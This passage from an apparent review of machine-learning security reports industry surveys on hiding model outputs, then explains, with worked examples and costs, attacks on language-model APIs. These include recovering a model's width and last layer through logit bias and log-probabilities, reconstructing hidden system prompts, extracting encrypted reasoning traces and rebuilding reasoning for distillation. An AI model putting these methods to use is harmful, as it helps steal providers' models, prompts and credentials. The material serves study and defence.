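| Robot arm whose policy outputs joint angles | The model has no scores |
| One-off grouping of existing customers | Nobody outside the company receives anything |
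| Fraud filter whose scores end up in a log that customers can read | The owner doesn't know that the scores are visible |

Only the first and last of these systems reveal confidence scores. A "yes" would also be hard to interpret, because an app may show only the best match simply to save screen space.

The mix of participants would also distort the percentages. If 60 of 100 surveyed owners had classifiers and half of those hid the scores, 30% of all the owners would be hiding scores. If a second survey of 100 owners included 90 with classifiers and half of those hid the scores, the figure would rise to 45%, even though classifier owners were no more likely to hide scores than before.

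A "does not apply" option, which the survey had for some other questions, would correct this percentage. But it would miss the owner of a house-price model who rounds every price to the nearest €10,000, and rounding is also an output transformation.

### Who could query the models

What the survey did measure was whether third parties could use four parts of a system: the training data, the weights, the queries and the outputs. The next table gives the most common combinations:

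| What third parties could access | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | 32.8% |
| Nothing | 25.1% |
| Queries only | 7.4% |
| Queries, outputs and training data | 2.6% |
| Queries, outputs and weights | 1.8% |
| All four | 1.8% |
| Other combinations | about 3% |
| At least one reply missing | 25.1% |

The 7.4% who accepted queries but returned no outputs to third parties would be an extreme case of withholding, but the paper is inconsistent about this group. According to its discussion of model stealing, third parties could see outputs but not choose the queries in about 10% of cases. That combination is too rare in the table to have its own row.

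Participants also estimated how many queries a third party could send during the whole time that the model was available:

| Number of queries | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| None | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.6% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | 15.5% |
| No reply | 19.1% |

The paper gives 15.6% and 15.5% in its text but swaps the two figures in its table. Grosse and colleagues concluded that companies tend to allow either very few queries or unlimited queries, while researchers mostly study attacks that need a number in between. Of the 40 model-stealing papers they compared with the survey, only five used fewer than 100 queries.

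The 36.5% may include companies that allowed a few queries, because the lowest option on the printed questionnaire was "fewer than 10". This matters because some label-only membership attacks need only one query.

### Why access to outputs doesn't mean access to scores

Participants who let third parties access outputs would have given the same answer whether they returned the label "dog", ten confidence scores or a house price. Outputs, considered separately from the other parts of the system, were freely available for 49.1% of participants and not accessible for 37%. The share who revealed confidence scores to third parties could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 63%, depending on what the outputs contained and how the remaining participants would have answered.

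Grosse and colleagues also counted clients, as well as employees, as people inside the company. A bank that sends a full confidence vector to each customer might therefore have reported no third-party access. Many published attacks need only a customer account.

Missing replies leave a wide range even for the question the survey did ask. The 32.8% who allowed only queries and outputs make up 44% of those who answered all four access questions. If everyone with a missing reply had allowed the same access, the 32.8% would rise to 58%.

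The participants could report only the access they knew about, and Grosse and colleagues warn that the real exposure may be higher. Scores that a service reveals by accident would not appear in the results. The questionnaire allowed participants to give an educated guess for the number of queries.

Grosse and colleagues put the margin of error at around 6%. This matches the usual formula for a share near one half at 95% confidence:

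$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{271}} \approx 0.06$$

The formula assumes that every practitioner was equally likely to take part, but the participants were volunteers, many of them from online groups for people interested in AI. A margin of 2% would require about 2,400 participants, and a larger sample recruited in the same way would still have the same bias.

The researchers also tested whether access to outputs or the number of queries was related to company size, team size or security knowledge, and found no statistically significant relationship. They suggest that the business model, the application or the industry may matter more. If so, some companies may withhold scores for reasons unrelated to attacks.

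### What the 2022 survey asked

Three of the four authors had already worked on *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 139 practitioners. It included two questions that would have helped to interpret the later results. One was about the main type of learning participants used. More than half named supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and 6.5% named reinforcement learning.

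The other question was about the labels they worked with:

| Type of label | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Categories | 67.6% |
| Structured labels, such as boxes around objects | 51% |
| Real numbers | 49% |
| No labels | 41.7% |

The shares total more than 200% because many people worked with several types. About half worked with real numbers, so non-discrete outputs were probably common well beyond reinforcement learning and data mining. But the question was about the labels in the data, and a model trained on the categories "fraud" and "legitimate" may still return a number to its users.

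The 2022 questionnaire covered security measures such as documentation, fail-safe plans, incident response and security testing. It had a general "mitigations" option but none for limiting outputs. The 2023 questionnaire left out the questions about learning and labels, so its data can't show how many of the 32.8% had a classifier with scores to withhold.

The 2022 participants also explained in their own words why they did or didn't consider an attack relevant. Seven dismissed model stealing because outsiders couldn't query their models, and three dismissed membership inference for the same reason. The researchers sorted the explanations into categories, including restricted access to data, restricted access to the model and checks by a person. No category specifically covered hiding part of the output. This is weak evidence that few participants thought of it as a defence, because the researchers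 may have counted any mentions of it in the general category of having a defence in place.

### A better set of questions

A new survey could begin by asking who receives the output and through which interface, because the public, paying customers and employees may see different amounts of detail. The next question would ask for the main thing that these users receive. The answer would determine the follow-up:

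| Main output | Follow-up question | Answer options |
|---|---|---|
| Label | What comes with the label? | Nothing; its score; the top few scores; all scores; logits |
| Number | Do you round it or add noise, and does it come with an error margin? | Exact, rounded or noisy; margin shown, hidden or not calculated |
| Action | What can the user observe? | Only its effects; the action itself; also the probabilities or estimated values |
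| Text | Can the user see how likely each word was? | No; for the chosen words; also for alternatives |
| Vector or map | How much detail does the user receive? | All of it; a coarser version; only the result of a search or comparison |
| Group or pattern found in existing data | Can the user submit new records? | No; yes, and receives only the group; yes, and also receives distances or scores |

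Every follow-up would also need the options "the model does not compute this" and "I don't know". All respondents would also say whether users can ask for more detail and why the owner chose this level of detail. Possible reasons include protection from attacks, simplicity, cost and a supplier's default settings.

For example, the owner of the house-price model would answer that customers receive a rounded number and that the model calculates no error margin. If the owner rounds only because exact prices would look too certain, the survey would record the rounding but not count it as a deliberate defence. An attacker faces the same rounding whatever the reason for it, so it is useful to record both the rounding and the reason.

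Survey questions about secrecy should offer answer options that describe specific practices. Grosse and colleagues had to discard four of their 2023 questions. For one of these, respondents rated how secret the model's input features were on a scale of up to 100. The answers averaged 50, with quartiles around 25 and 75, as random answers would.

Branching leaves fewer people to answer each follow-up question. If 6.5% of a new sample of 271 worked mainly with reinforcement learning, as in 2022, that group would have only about 18 people, and the margin of error for their answers would be about 23 percentage points. Reducing the margin to ten points would take about 96 such people, or nearly 1,500 participants recruited in the same way. Recruiting robotics and game developers directly would be easier. The pretests should also include at least one person for each type of output.

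### Checking the services themselves

A later survey, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), had only 12 professional participants. Its hypotheses were about their backgrounds, their training and what influences security practice, rather than what their models return. Nine of the 12 had worked with regression models but only one with reinforcement learning, so the study was too small to compare types of output.

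Researchers can check what public services return without asking their owners. *Data Isotopes for Data Provenance in DNNs* (2022) lists the outputs of five image-recognition services. Amazon's and Microsoft's face-recognition services and Apple's object classifier returned every label with a score above a threshold. Face++, a face-recognition platform, returned at most five matches, and Google's ML Kit returned five by default. Users of most of these services could change the threshold to get more or fewer results, so it did little to restrict an attacker.

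Prediction services may also return a short list for reasons other than security. According to *SoK* (2023), a review of how researchers evaluate black-box attacks, most real services return only a few classes to reduce network traffic. Google's Cloud Vision chooses from tens of thousands of labels, and few customers would want a score for each.

The largest of these checks covered language models, which compute a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, tested whether services would return the logarithms of these probabilities. They used OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, and found 813 endpoints, each offering one model from one provider. They sent each endpoint the letter "x" and asked for one token in reply. They then repeated the request to the 710 that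 answered, this time also asking for log-probabilities.

Only 164 endpoints, or 23%, returned token probabilities. Fireworks AI and Azure returned them for the five most likely tokens, xAI for eight, and the other providers for 20. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) also gives 20 as the typical limit for commercial services. Top-k truncation is therefore common even among providers that return probabilities.

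Many endpoints on OpenRouter serve open-weight models, which anyone can download and run to see every logit. Their providers may not have built or enabled the option, so we can't conclude that providers of the other 77% were defending their models.

The result can also depend on how the model is accessed. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) reports that Gemini's native interface didn't return log-probabilities but Google's Vertex AI platform did. A Google employee asked whether Gemini hides its scores could therefore have answered yes or no, depending on the interface. Limits can also vary across one company's products. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) notes that DeepSeek documents a limit of 20 alternatives per token, but that some endpoints for reasoning models may restrict the option.

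Chauvin and colleagues used the probabilities to detect when a provider changes a model without telling its customers. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year per endpoint, compared with $146 and $332 for two other methods that use only the model's text. Owners who withhold the probabilities make this kind of monitoring much more expensive.

Checks like these can't replace a survey, because they cover only services that outsiders can use. They reveal little about regression models, robots or internal data mining, and they don't show whether withholding an output stopped any attacks. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, reviewed 120 studies of language-model services and found that researchers tested defences on services in commercial use at less than half the rate they tested attacks.

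### Official guidance

Published guidance is more specific about attacks than about how much output detail to return. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues (2025) classes membership inference and model extraction as privacy attacks. It also distinguishes score-based from decision-based evasion, which can help an owner see which attacks would lose the information they use if the service returned only labels. The accidental exposure that MITRE describes gives owners who hide their scores a reason to check the service's full replies and logs too.

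OWASP, which is not a regulator, most directly recommends removing confidence scores or making them coarser. That advice does little for the owner of a steering policy or a price model, which may have no score to hide.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act names poisoning and evasion among the attacks to address, but it calls for measures "where appropriate". Grosse and colleagues consider this wording crucial because access varies so much between systems. Data-protection law also gives companies a reason to limit leaks. In the 2022 survey, three participants said membership inference mattered because it could put them in breach of regulations, and one of them named the EU's General Data Protection Regulation.

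Companies also have to decide whether a defence is worth its cost. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies don't need models trained to resist attacks, because changes elsewhere in the system are often cheaper. In their example, a model is 95% accurate, 1% of its inputs are attacks, and every error costs the same. A resistant model would have to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using, even before the extra cost of training it. Withholding scores avoids that training cost and doesn't make the labels less accurate, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how much users need the scores.

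## Language-model interfaces, 2023 to 2026

A language model generates text by repeated classification. At each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, applies softmax, and draws the next token from the resulting probabilities. GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, so it produces about 100,000 confidence scores for each token it generates. A service that returns only the text withholds almost all of this information.

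Many services give developers the log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of the probabilities, of the few likeliest tokens at each step. A probability of 0.5 has a log-probability of −0.69, and a probability of 0.01 has one of −4.61. Some services also let the user set a logit bias, a number that the service adds to the logit of a chosen token before softmax. OpenAI accepted biases between −100 and 100 for up to 300 tokens. A developer who wants a yes-or-no answer can add 100 to the logits of "yes" and "no", and the model will almost never write anything else.

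In 2024 two research groups showed that customers could combine these options to learn facts about commercial models that their owners kept secret.

### Why logits reveal a model's width

Before a language model computes the logits, it condenses the prompt into a list of h numbers, the hidden vector. The length h is the model's hidden width. The last layer multiplies the hidden vector by a fixed matrix W, which has one row per token:

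$$z = W\,g(p)$$

Here p is the prompt, g(p) is the hidden vector and z is the list of logits. The vocabulary is much larger than the width of the hidden vector. The LLaMA models, for example, had vocabularies of 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192.

Take a toy model with four tokens and a width of two:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Prompt | Hidden vector | Logit for "tea" | "coffee" | "water" | "milk" |
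|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| B | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| C | (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

An attacker who sees only the logits can notice that the reply to C equals twice the reply to A plus the reply to B. Every further reply is also a combination of the first two, because any pair of numbers is a combination of (1, 2) and (3, 1), and multiplying by W preserves the combination. However many prompts the attacker sends, only two replies are independent, so the width is two.

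With a real model, the attacker collects replies to random prompts until new ones are no longer independent of the earlier ones. Rounding errors make every reply look slightly independent, so the attacker calculates the singular values of the replies, which measure how much each independent direction contributes, and looks for a sudden drop.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) tested this on open models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. They estimated a width of 2,047 for Pythia 1.4B, whose true width is 2,048, and the correct width of 8,192 for LLaMA 65B. The one clear miss was GPT-2 Small, where they got 757 instead of 768 because the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

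Log-probabilities work as well as logits, because within each reply the two differ only by a constant, which disappears when the attacker subtracts one token's value from all the others. Subtracting the "tea" column turns the three replies into (0, 1, 2, −1), (0, −2, 1, 2) and (0, 0, 5, 0), and the third still equals the second plus twice the first.

The replies also reveal most of W. Side by side, the replies to A and B form a matrix equal to W multiplied by an unknown 2 × 2 matrix whose columns are the two hidden vectors. The attacker can't separate the two factors, because a different W with different hidden vectors could produce the same logits.

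### From five log-probabilities to all of them

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial service that returned every logit. OpenAI returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens, but attackers could use the logit bias to get around this limit.

Suppose "tea" is the most likely next token, with a logit of 8, and "zebra" has a logit of −3. The attacker adds a bias of 20 to "zebra", which raises its logit to 17 and puts it in the top five. The service now reports a log-probability for "zebra" that is 9 higher than the one for "tea". Subtracting the bias of 20 gives −11, the true difference between the two logits.

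Each query can lift four tokens into the top five alongside "tea", so covering a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries per prompt. Finding the width takes fewer queries, because the attacker needs only slightly more tokens than the width. For a width of 4,096, the attacker needs about 4,100 tokens for each of 4,100 prompts, which takes about 4.2 million queries at four tokens per query. Copying the whole last layer would take about 100 million queries.

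A much stricter interface would still reveal other tokens' probabilities. Carlini and colleagues considered one that returns only the top token's log-probability and lets users lower the logits of other tokens by exactly 1. Lowering one token's logit raises the probabilities of all the others. If the top token is "tea", and lowering "milk" raises its probability from 0.5000 to 0.5032, "milk" must have had a probability of about 0.01. This method is less precise, because lowering a token with a probability of one in a million would raise the probability of "tea" by only 0.0000003.

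With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues attacked five of its models:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of copying the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Kept secret at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Kept secret at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

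OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. To keep the weights secure, the researchers did not copy the last layers of the three newer models.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, discovered the same weakness independently and did publish an estimate of gpt-3.5-turbo's width. They collected nearly 6,000 full vectors in February 2024 and found that the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because widths are usually powers of two and any faulty replies would have inflated the count. Most known models of that width have around 7 billion parameters. The estimate is weaker evidence than a width confirmed by OpenAI, and a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token could be much larger than 7 billion.

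The researchers also found that repeating a query gave slightly different replies, perhaps because OpenAI ran several copies of the model on different hardware. They left two tokens unbiased in every query and used the difference between them to recognise which copy had answered. With four copies, the variation raised the estimated cost of collecting enough vectors from $512 to $2,724, making it a mild but accidental defence.

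The attack can't go beyond the last layer because it depends on that layer being linear. Methods that recover all of a small ReLU network's weights don't work here either, since they need continuous inputs and a prompt consists of tokens. A competitor therefore learns roughly how big the model is, but doesn't get a model that can generate text.

### What providers changed, and the new price

The researchers warned the affected companies in December 2023, according to their blog post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). After the customary 90 days, Google restricted queries that combine a logit bias with log-probabilities, and OpenAI did the same on 3 March 2024. Anthropic had never offered a logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

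OpenAI's customers noticed the change. In the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, one wrote that a bias still affected which words the model chose but no longer affected the reported log-probabilities. In *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, another noted that the service now returned 20 log-probabilities instead of five. OpenAI had therefore blocked the cheapest attack while showing customers more scores than before.

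An attacker can still ignore the log-probabilities and watch which word the model writes. If the service always picks the likeliest token, "zebra" replaces "tea" once its bias exceeds 11. Trying biases of 50, 25, 12.5, 6.25 and so on closes in on 11, which again gives the difference between the logits. This is Lowd and Meek's line search, with the bias in place of a feature. Carlini and colleagues measured how much more it costs:

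| What the user sees, in addition to setting biases | Queries per logit | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|
| Five log-probabilities | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| One log-probability | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Only the word, searching one token at a time | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Only the word, with the best method | 3.7 | 18.0 |

The best method without log-probabilities takes about 15 times as many queries as the best one with them. Carlini and colleagues estimate that it costs about ten times as much overall, which would raise the cost of finding gpt-3.5-turbo-1106's width from $800 to $8,000. That price might deter a hobbyist but would not deter a rival company.

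Finlayson and colleagues found a way to recover later vectors with fewer queries. In the toy model, an attacker who already has the replies to A and B needs only the first two logits for C. If those are 5 and 5, the only combination that fits is twice A plus B, so the other two must be 10 and 5. For a model with 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, this method reduces the queries per vector from 25,000 to about 1,000 when log-probabilities are available. The proportional saving is the same when they are not. One attacker could also publish the first set of replies for others to use.

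Removing the logit bias would stop every version of the attack known in 2024, but developers would lose a tool for controlling the output. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing it with a list of tokens that the model must not write. They also propose disguising the model's width by adding random dimensions, which made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024. Finlayson and colleagues prefer to leave the access open, partly because the set of possible replies acts as a fingerprint that lets outsiders detect unannounced changes to a model.

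### What services still return

Zhang, Rando and colleagues show in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* that 20 log-probabilities can reveal which number format a model uses, even without a logit bias. Softmax shifts all the logits by the same constant, so they search for a constant that turns all 20 log-probabilities back into numbers that a given format can represent.

For example, the 16-bit format BF16 can represent only multiples of 0.125 between 16 and 32. If all 20 logits lie in that range, their log-probabilities differ by exact multiples of 0.125. The 32-bit format FP32 has steps of about 0.000002 in the same range, so logits stored in it would almost never show this pattern. Rounding the log-probabilities to two decimals would not hide the pattern, since every difference would still be within about 0.01 of a multiple of 0.125.

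The researchers used a single reply from each model to find that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 used FP32 logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used BF16. The number format is a minor secret, but the result also shows that OpenAI and Google were still selling access to log-probabilities well after the 2024 attacks.

Such access is far from universal, since most of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues checked in 2025 returned no token probabilities.

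### Reconstructing a hidden prompt

Companies that build a product on a language model often add a hidden system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before each user's message. The next-token probabilities depend partly on this hidden text, so they carry information about it. If "Celsius" is unusually likely after "The temperature is", the instructions may mention metric units.

Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, trained a second model to reconstruct a prompt from one vector of next-token probabilities. They split the vector's 32,000 entries into 42 pieces of 768 numbers, the size of the second model's input for one word, and fed in the pieces as if they were a 42-word sentence. On Llama 2 7B, this method recovered 27% of prompts exactly. The average F1 score, which measures how many tokens the guess and the true prompt share, was 78 out of 100.

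Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, recovered prompts using the probabilities from several successive words of the reply. Uncompressed, this input would be 32,000 numbers per word. But the logits are combinations of only h independent directions, where h is the model's width, so the researchers could compress each vector to about h numbers without losing information. With a width of 4,096, the vectors for 16 words take up 65,536 numbers, about as many as two uncompressed vectors. The method exactly recovered 2 to 3.5 times as many prompts as earlier methods did. On one test set, the share rose from 17% to 60%.

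These attacks need the full vector, so they become more expensive when a service restricts the logit bias or returns only 20 log-probabilities. Attackers who see only text have less information, but *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) describes a method that reconstructs a user's prompt from a single written reply, or a system prompt from several. The method assumes that the attacker has the model's weights, which is realistic for a service built on an open model such as Qwen or DeepSeek. With the weights, the attacker can calculate how likely any guessed prompt is to produce the observed reply. For a closed model, they would have to estimate this likelihood by other means.

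Withholding the probabilities also does nothing to stop an attacker from talking the model into repeating its instructions.

### Testing whether a model has read a text

Membership inference on a language model usually starts from the loss, which is the average negative log-probability the model assigns to a text's tokens. A four-token phrase whose tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.7 has a loss of 0.18, while one with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 has a loss of 1.00. A low loss suggests that the model was trained on the phrase, though common phrases also have low losses.

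OpenAI's interface once let users combine options to get the log-probability of every token in their prompt, so one query gave the loss of a whole document. The company removed this combination in 2023. An attacker can still send the text that precedes each token and look for that token among the 20 most likely. This takes one query per token and misses unlikely tokens, such as rare names, which can be the most revealing.

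Without log-probabilities, the attacker can still send the beginning of a document and see whether the model continues it word for word. If each of the next 50 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the exact continuation has a probability of $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%, and should appear about once in 200 attempts. If each token has a probability of 0.5, it would appear about once in a million billion attempts. Text output can therefore expose passages the model has memorised almost perfectly, but it hides smaller differences that log-probabilities would show.

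Measured comparisons of attacks with and without access to output probabilities have given mixed results. In the 2026 tests on robot models, hiding the probabilities would have helped to protect π₀-fast but not OpenVLA. The attackers in those tests could compare the output with recorded movements. An open-ended question to a chatbot has no single recorded answer, so these results may not apply to ordinary text.

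### Withholding the reasoning

Many recent language models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This text is valuable to competitors for distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The reasoning shows each step of the method, which a model trained only on final answers would have to infer.

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all stopped returning their models' full reasoning in readable form by July 2026. They returned a summary or nothing readable, along with an encrypted copy of the reasoning. The customer's software sends this copy back with the next message, so the companies don't have to store it.

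The encryption was flawed because other models from the same company could read the encrypted text, and the researchers got weaker models to write out the reasoning of stronger ones. They also decoded 315,320 blocks that developers had posted publicly, and found 182 passwords, keys and other credentials that the developers couldn't have seen. In a blog post about the paper, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that the same attacks stopped working after they warned the companies.

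Repairing the encryption protects the full reasoning, but attackers can try to reconstruct it from the answers and summaries the service still shows. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) start with a weaker open model with visible reasoning. They summarise that reasoning and train an "inversion model" to reconstruct the full reasoning from a question, answer and summary. They then apply the inversion model to the answers and summaries from the service's stronger model, and train a student model on the reconstructed reasoning.

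They first tested the method on DeepSeek's R1, whose reasoning is public, so they could compare the rebuilt text with the real thing. The next table shows two student models' scores on JEEBench, a set of difficult science and mathematics questions:

| What the student trained on | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 28.3% | 16.6% |
| R1's answers | 21.6% | 17.2% |
| R1's answers and summaries | 24.0% | 18.2% |
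| Reasoning rebuilt from answers | 29.7% | 16.3% |
| Reasoning rebuilt from answers and summaries | 36.3% | 24.2% |
| R1's real reasoning | 43.7% | 23.8% |

Real reasoning raised Qwen's score by 15.4 points. Reasoning rebuilt with summaries gave about half of that gain, and reasoning rebuilt from answers alone gave less than a tenth. Llama got the whole gain with summaries and none of it without them. In this test, withholding the summary as well as the reasoning would have stopped most of the copying. The protection was weaker against an attacker who trained the inversion model on R1's own reasoning, since Qwen then reached 33.2% without summaries.

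Zhang and colleagues also attacked GPT-5.4 mini, whose reasoning is hidden. Querying it with 10,000 questions cost $173. Llama scored 52.4% on a mathematics test after training on the rebuilt reasoning, compared with 16.4% after training directly on the summaries and answers. This comparison overstates the benefit of the attack, because Llama scored 42.1% before any of this training. Training on R1's freely available reasoning would have raised its score to 59.6%. The attack makes more sense when no open model performs nearly as well as the one under attack.

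### What further training does to the defence

Companies that distil a model usually go on to train it with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many problems and the training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether this makes up for the missing reasoning. They had a small model expand summaries into full reasoning, without training it for the purpose. The table gives a 3-billion-parameter Llama student's average score on two harder mathematics tests:

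| What the student learned from first | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.9% | 16.1% |
| Expanded summaries | 10.4% | 21.8% |
| Full reasoning | 13.1% | 21.5% |

After reinforcement learning, students trained on summaries did as well as those trained on full reasoning, and both did better than a student that had only reinforcement learning. Reasoning that the small model wrote without the summaries gave no benefit, so the useful information came from the summaries. The researchers got similar results with summaries and answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, which they compared with full reasoning extracted by a variant of the earlier attack.

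The student trained on summaries did not match the one trained on full reasoning on every test. On an easier test, it scored 36.7% after reinforcement learning, compared with 48.7% for the student trained on full reasoning and 40.7% for reinforcement learning alone. A second round of training on harder problems removed this shortfall but opened a gap of about two points on the harder tests. The students were far smaller than commercial models, and the tests covered only mathematics. With Qwen students, distillation from either summaries or full reasoning made no difference after reinforcement learning.

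Javaheri and colleagues also tested antidistillation sampling, which shows the full reasoning but changes the word choice to make it bad training material. The method resembles prediction poisoning for classifiers. In their main experiment, the defence lowered a student's score from 38.0% to 30.7%, but reinforcement learning then erased the difference. The defence had little to prevent in that experiment, since the undefended student ended up at 40.6% and a student with no distillation at 40.3%.

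A second experiment, with a Llama student, is more informative. After reinforcement learning, the student scored 27.9% when distilled from undefended reasoning, 22.3% when distilled from reasoning protected by a mild version of the defence, and 24.3% with no distillation. The defence worked, since distilling the protected reasoning lowered the student's score. However, even this mild version cut the original model's accuracy by 10%, which few providers would accept.

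Attackers may not need summaries if they can get the model to include its reasoning in its answer. *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (2026) offers initial evidence that reasoning elicited this way improves smaller models too. A provider could shorten the answers, but Javaheri and colleagues point out that leaving steps out of a proof would also harm a mathematician who needs them.

### Distillation on an industrial scale

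In February 2026 Anthropic said that Chinese laboratories had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and security. Google described an attack on Gemini that used 100,000 queries.

In April 2026 the White House accused groups, most of them based in China, of copying American models through networks of proxy accounts, Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). China's foreign ministry called the accusation "slander", according to *US accuses China of industrial scale AI theft*, a summary of press reports.

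On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reported. They described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop. They also accepted that distillation is a legitimate research technique, as Intelligence Community News noted in *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*; the dispute is about copying restricted models without permission.

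The accusations don't show how much hiding the reasoning slowed anyone down, because nobody outside the companies knows what the resulting models would have been like with full reasoning or with none. Anthropic's figures do, however, show why limits on individual accounts are weak. They work out at about 670 exchanges per account, which could pass for an ordinary customer's use. At that rate, 15 accounts could have collected all 10,000 replies that Zhang and colleagues used against GPT-5.4 mini. Javaheri and colleagues therefore argue that providers should look for patterns across many queries and accounts, although existing systems of this kind seem to recognise campaigns only after the data has been collected.
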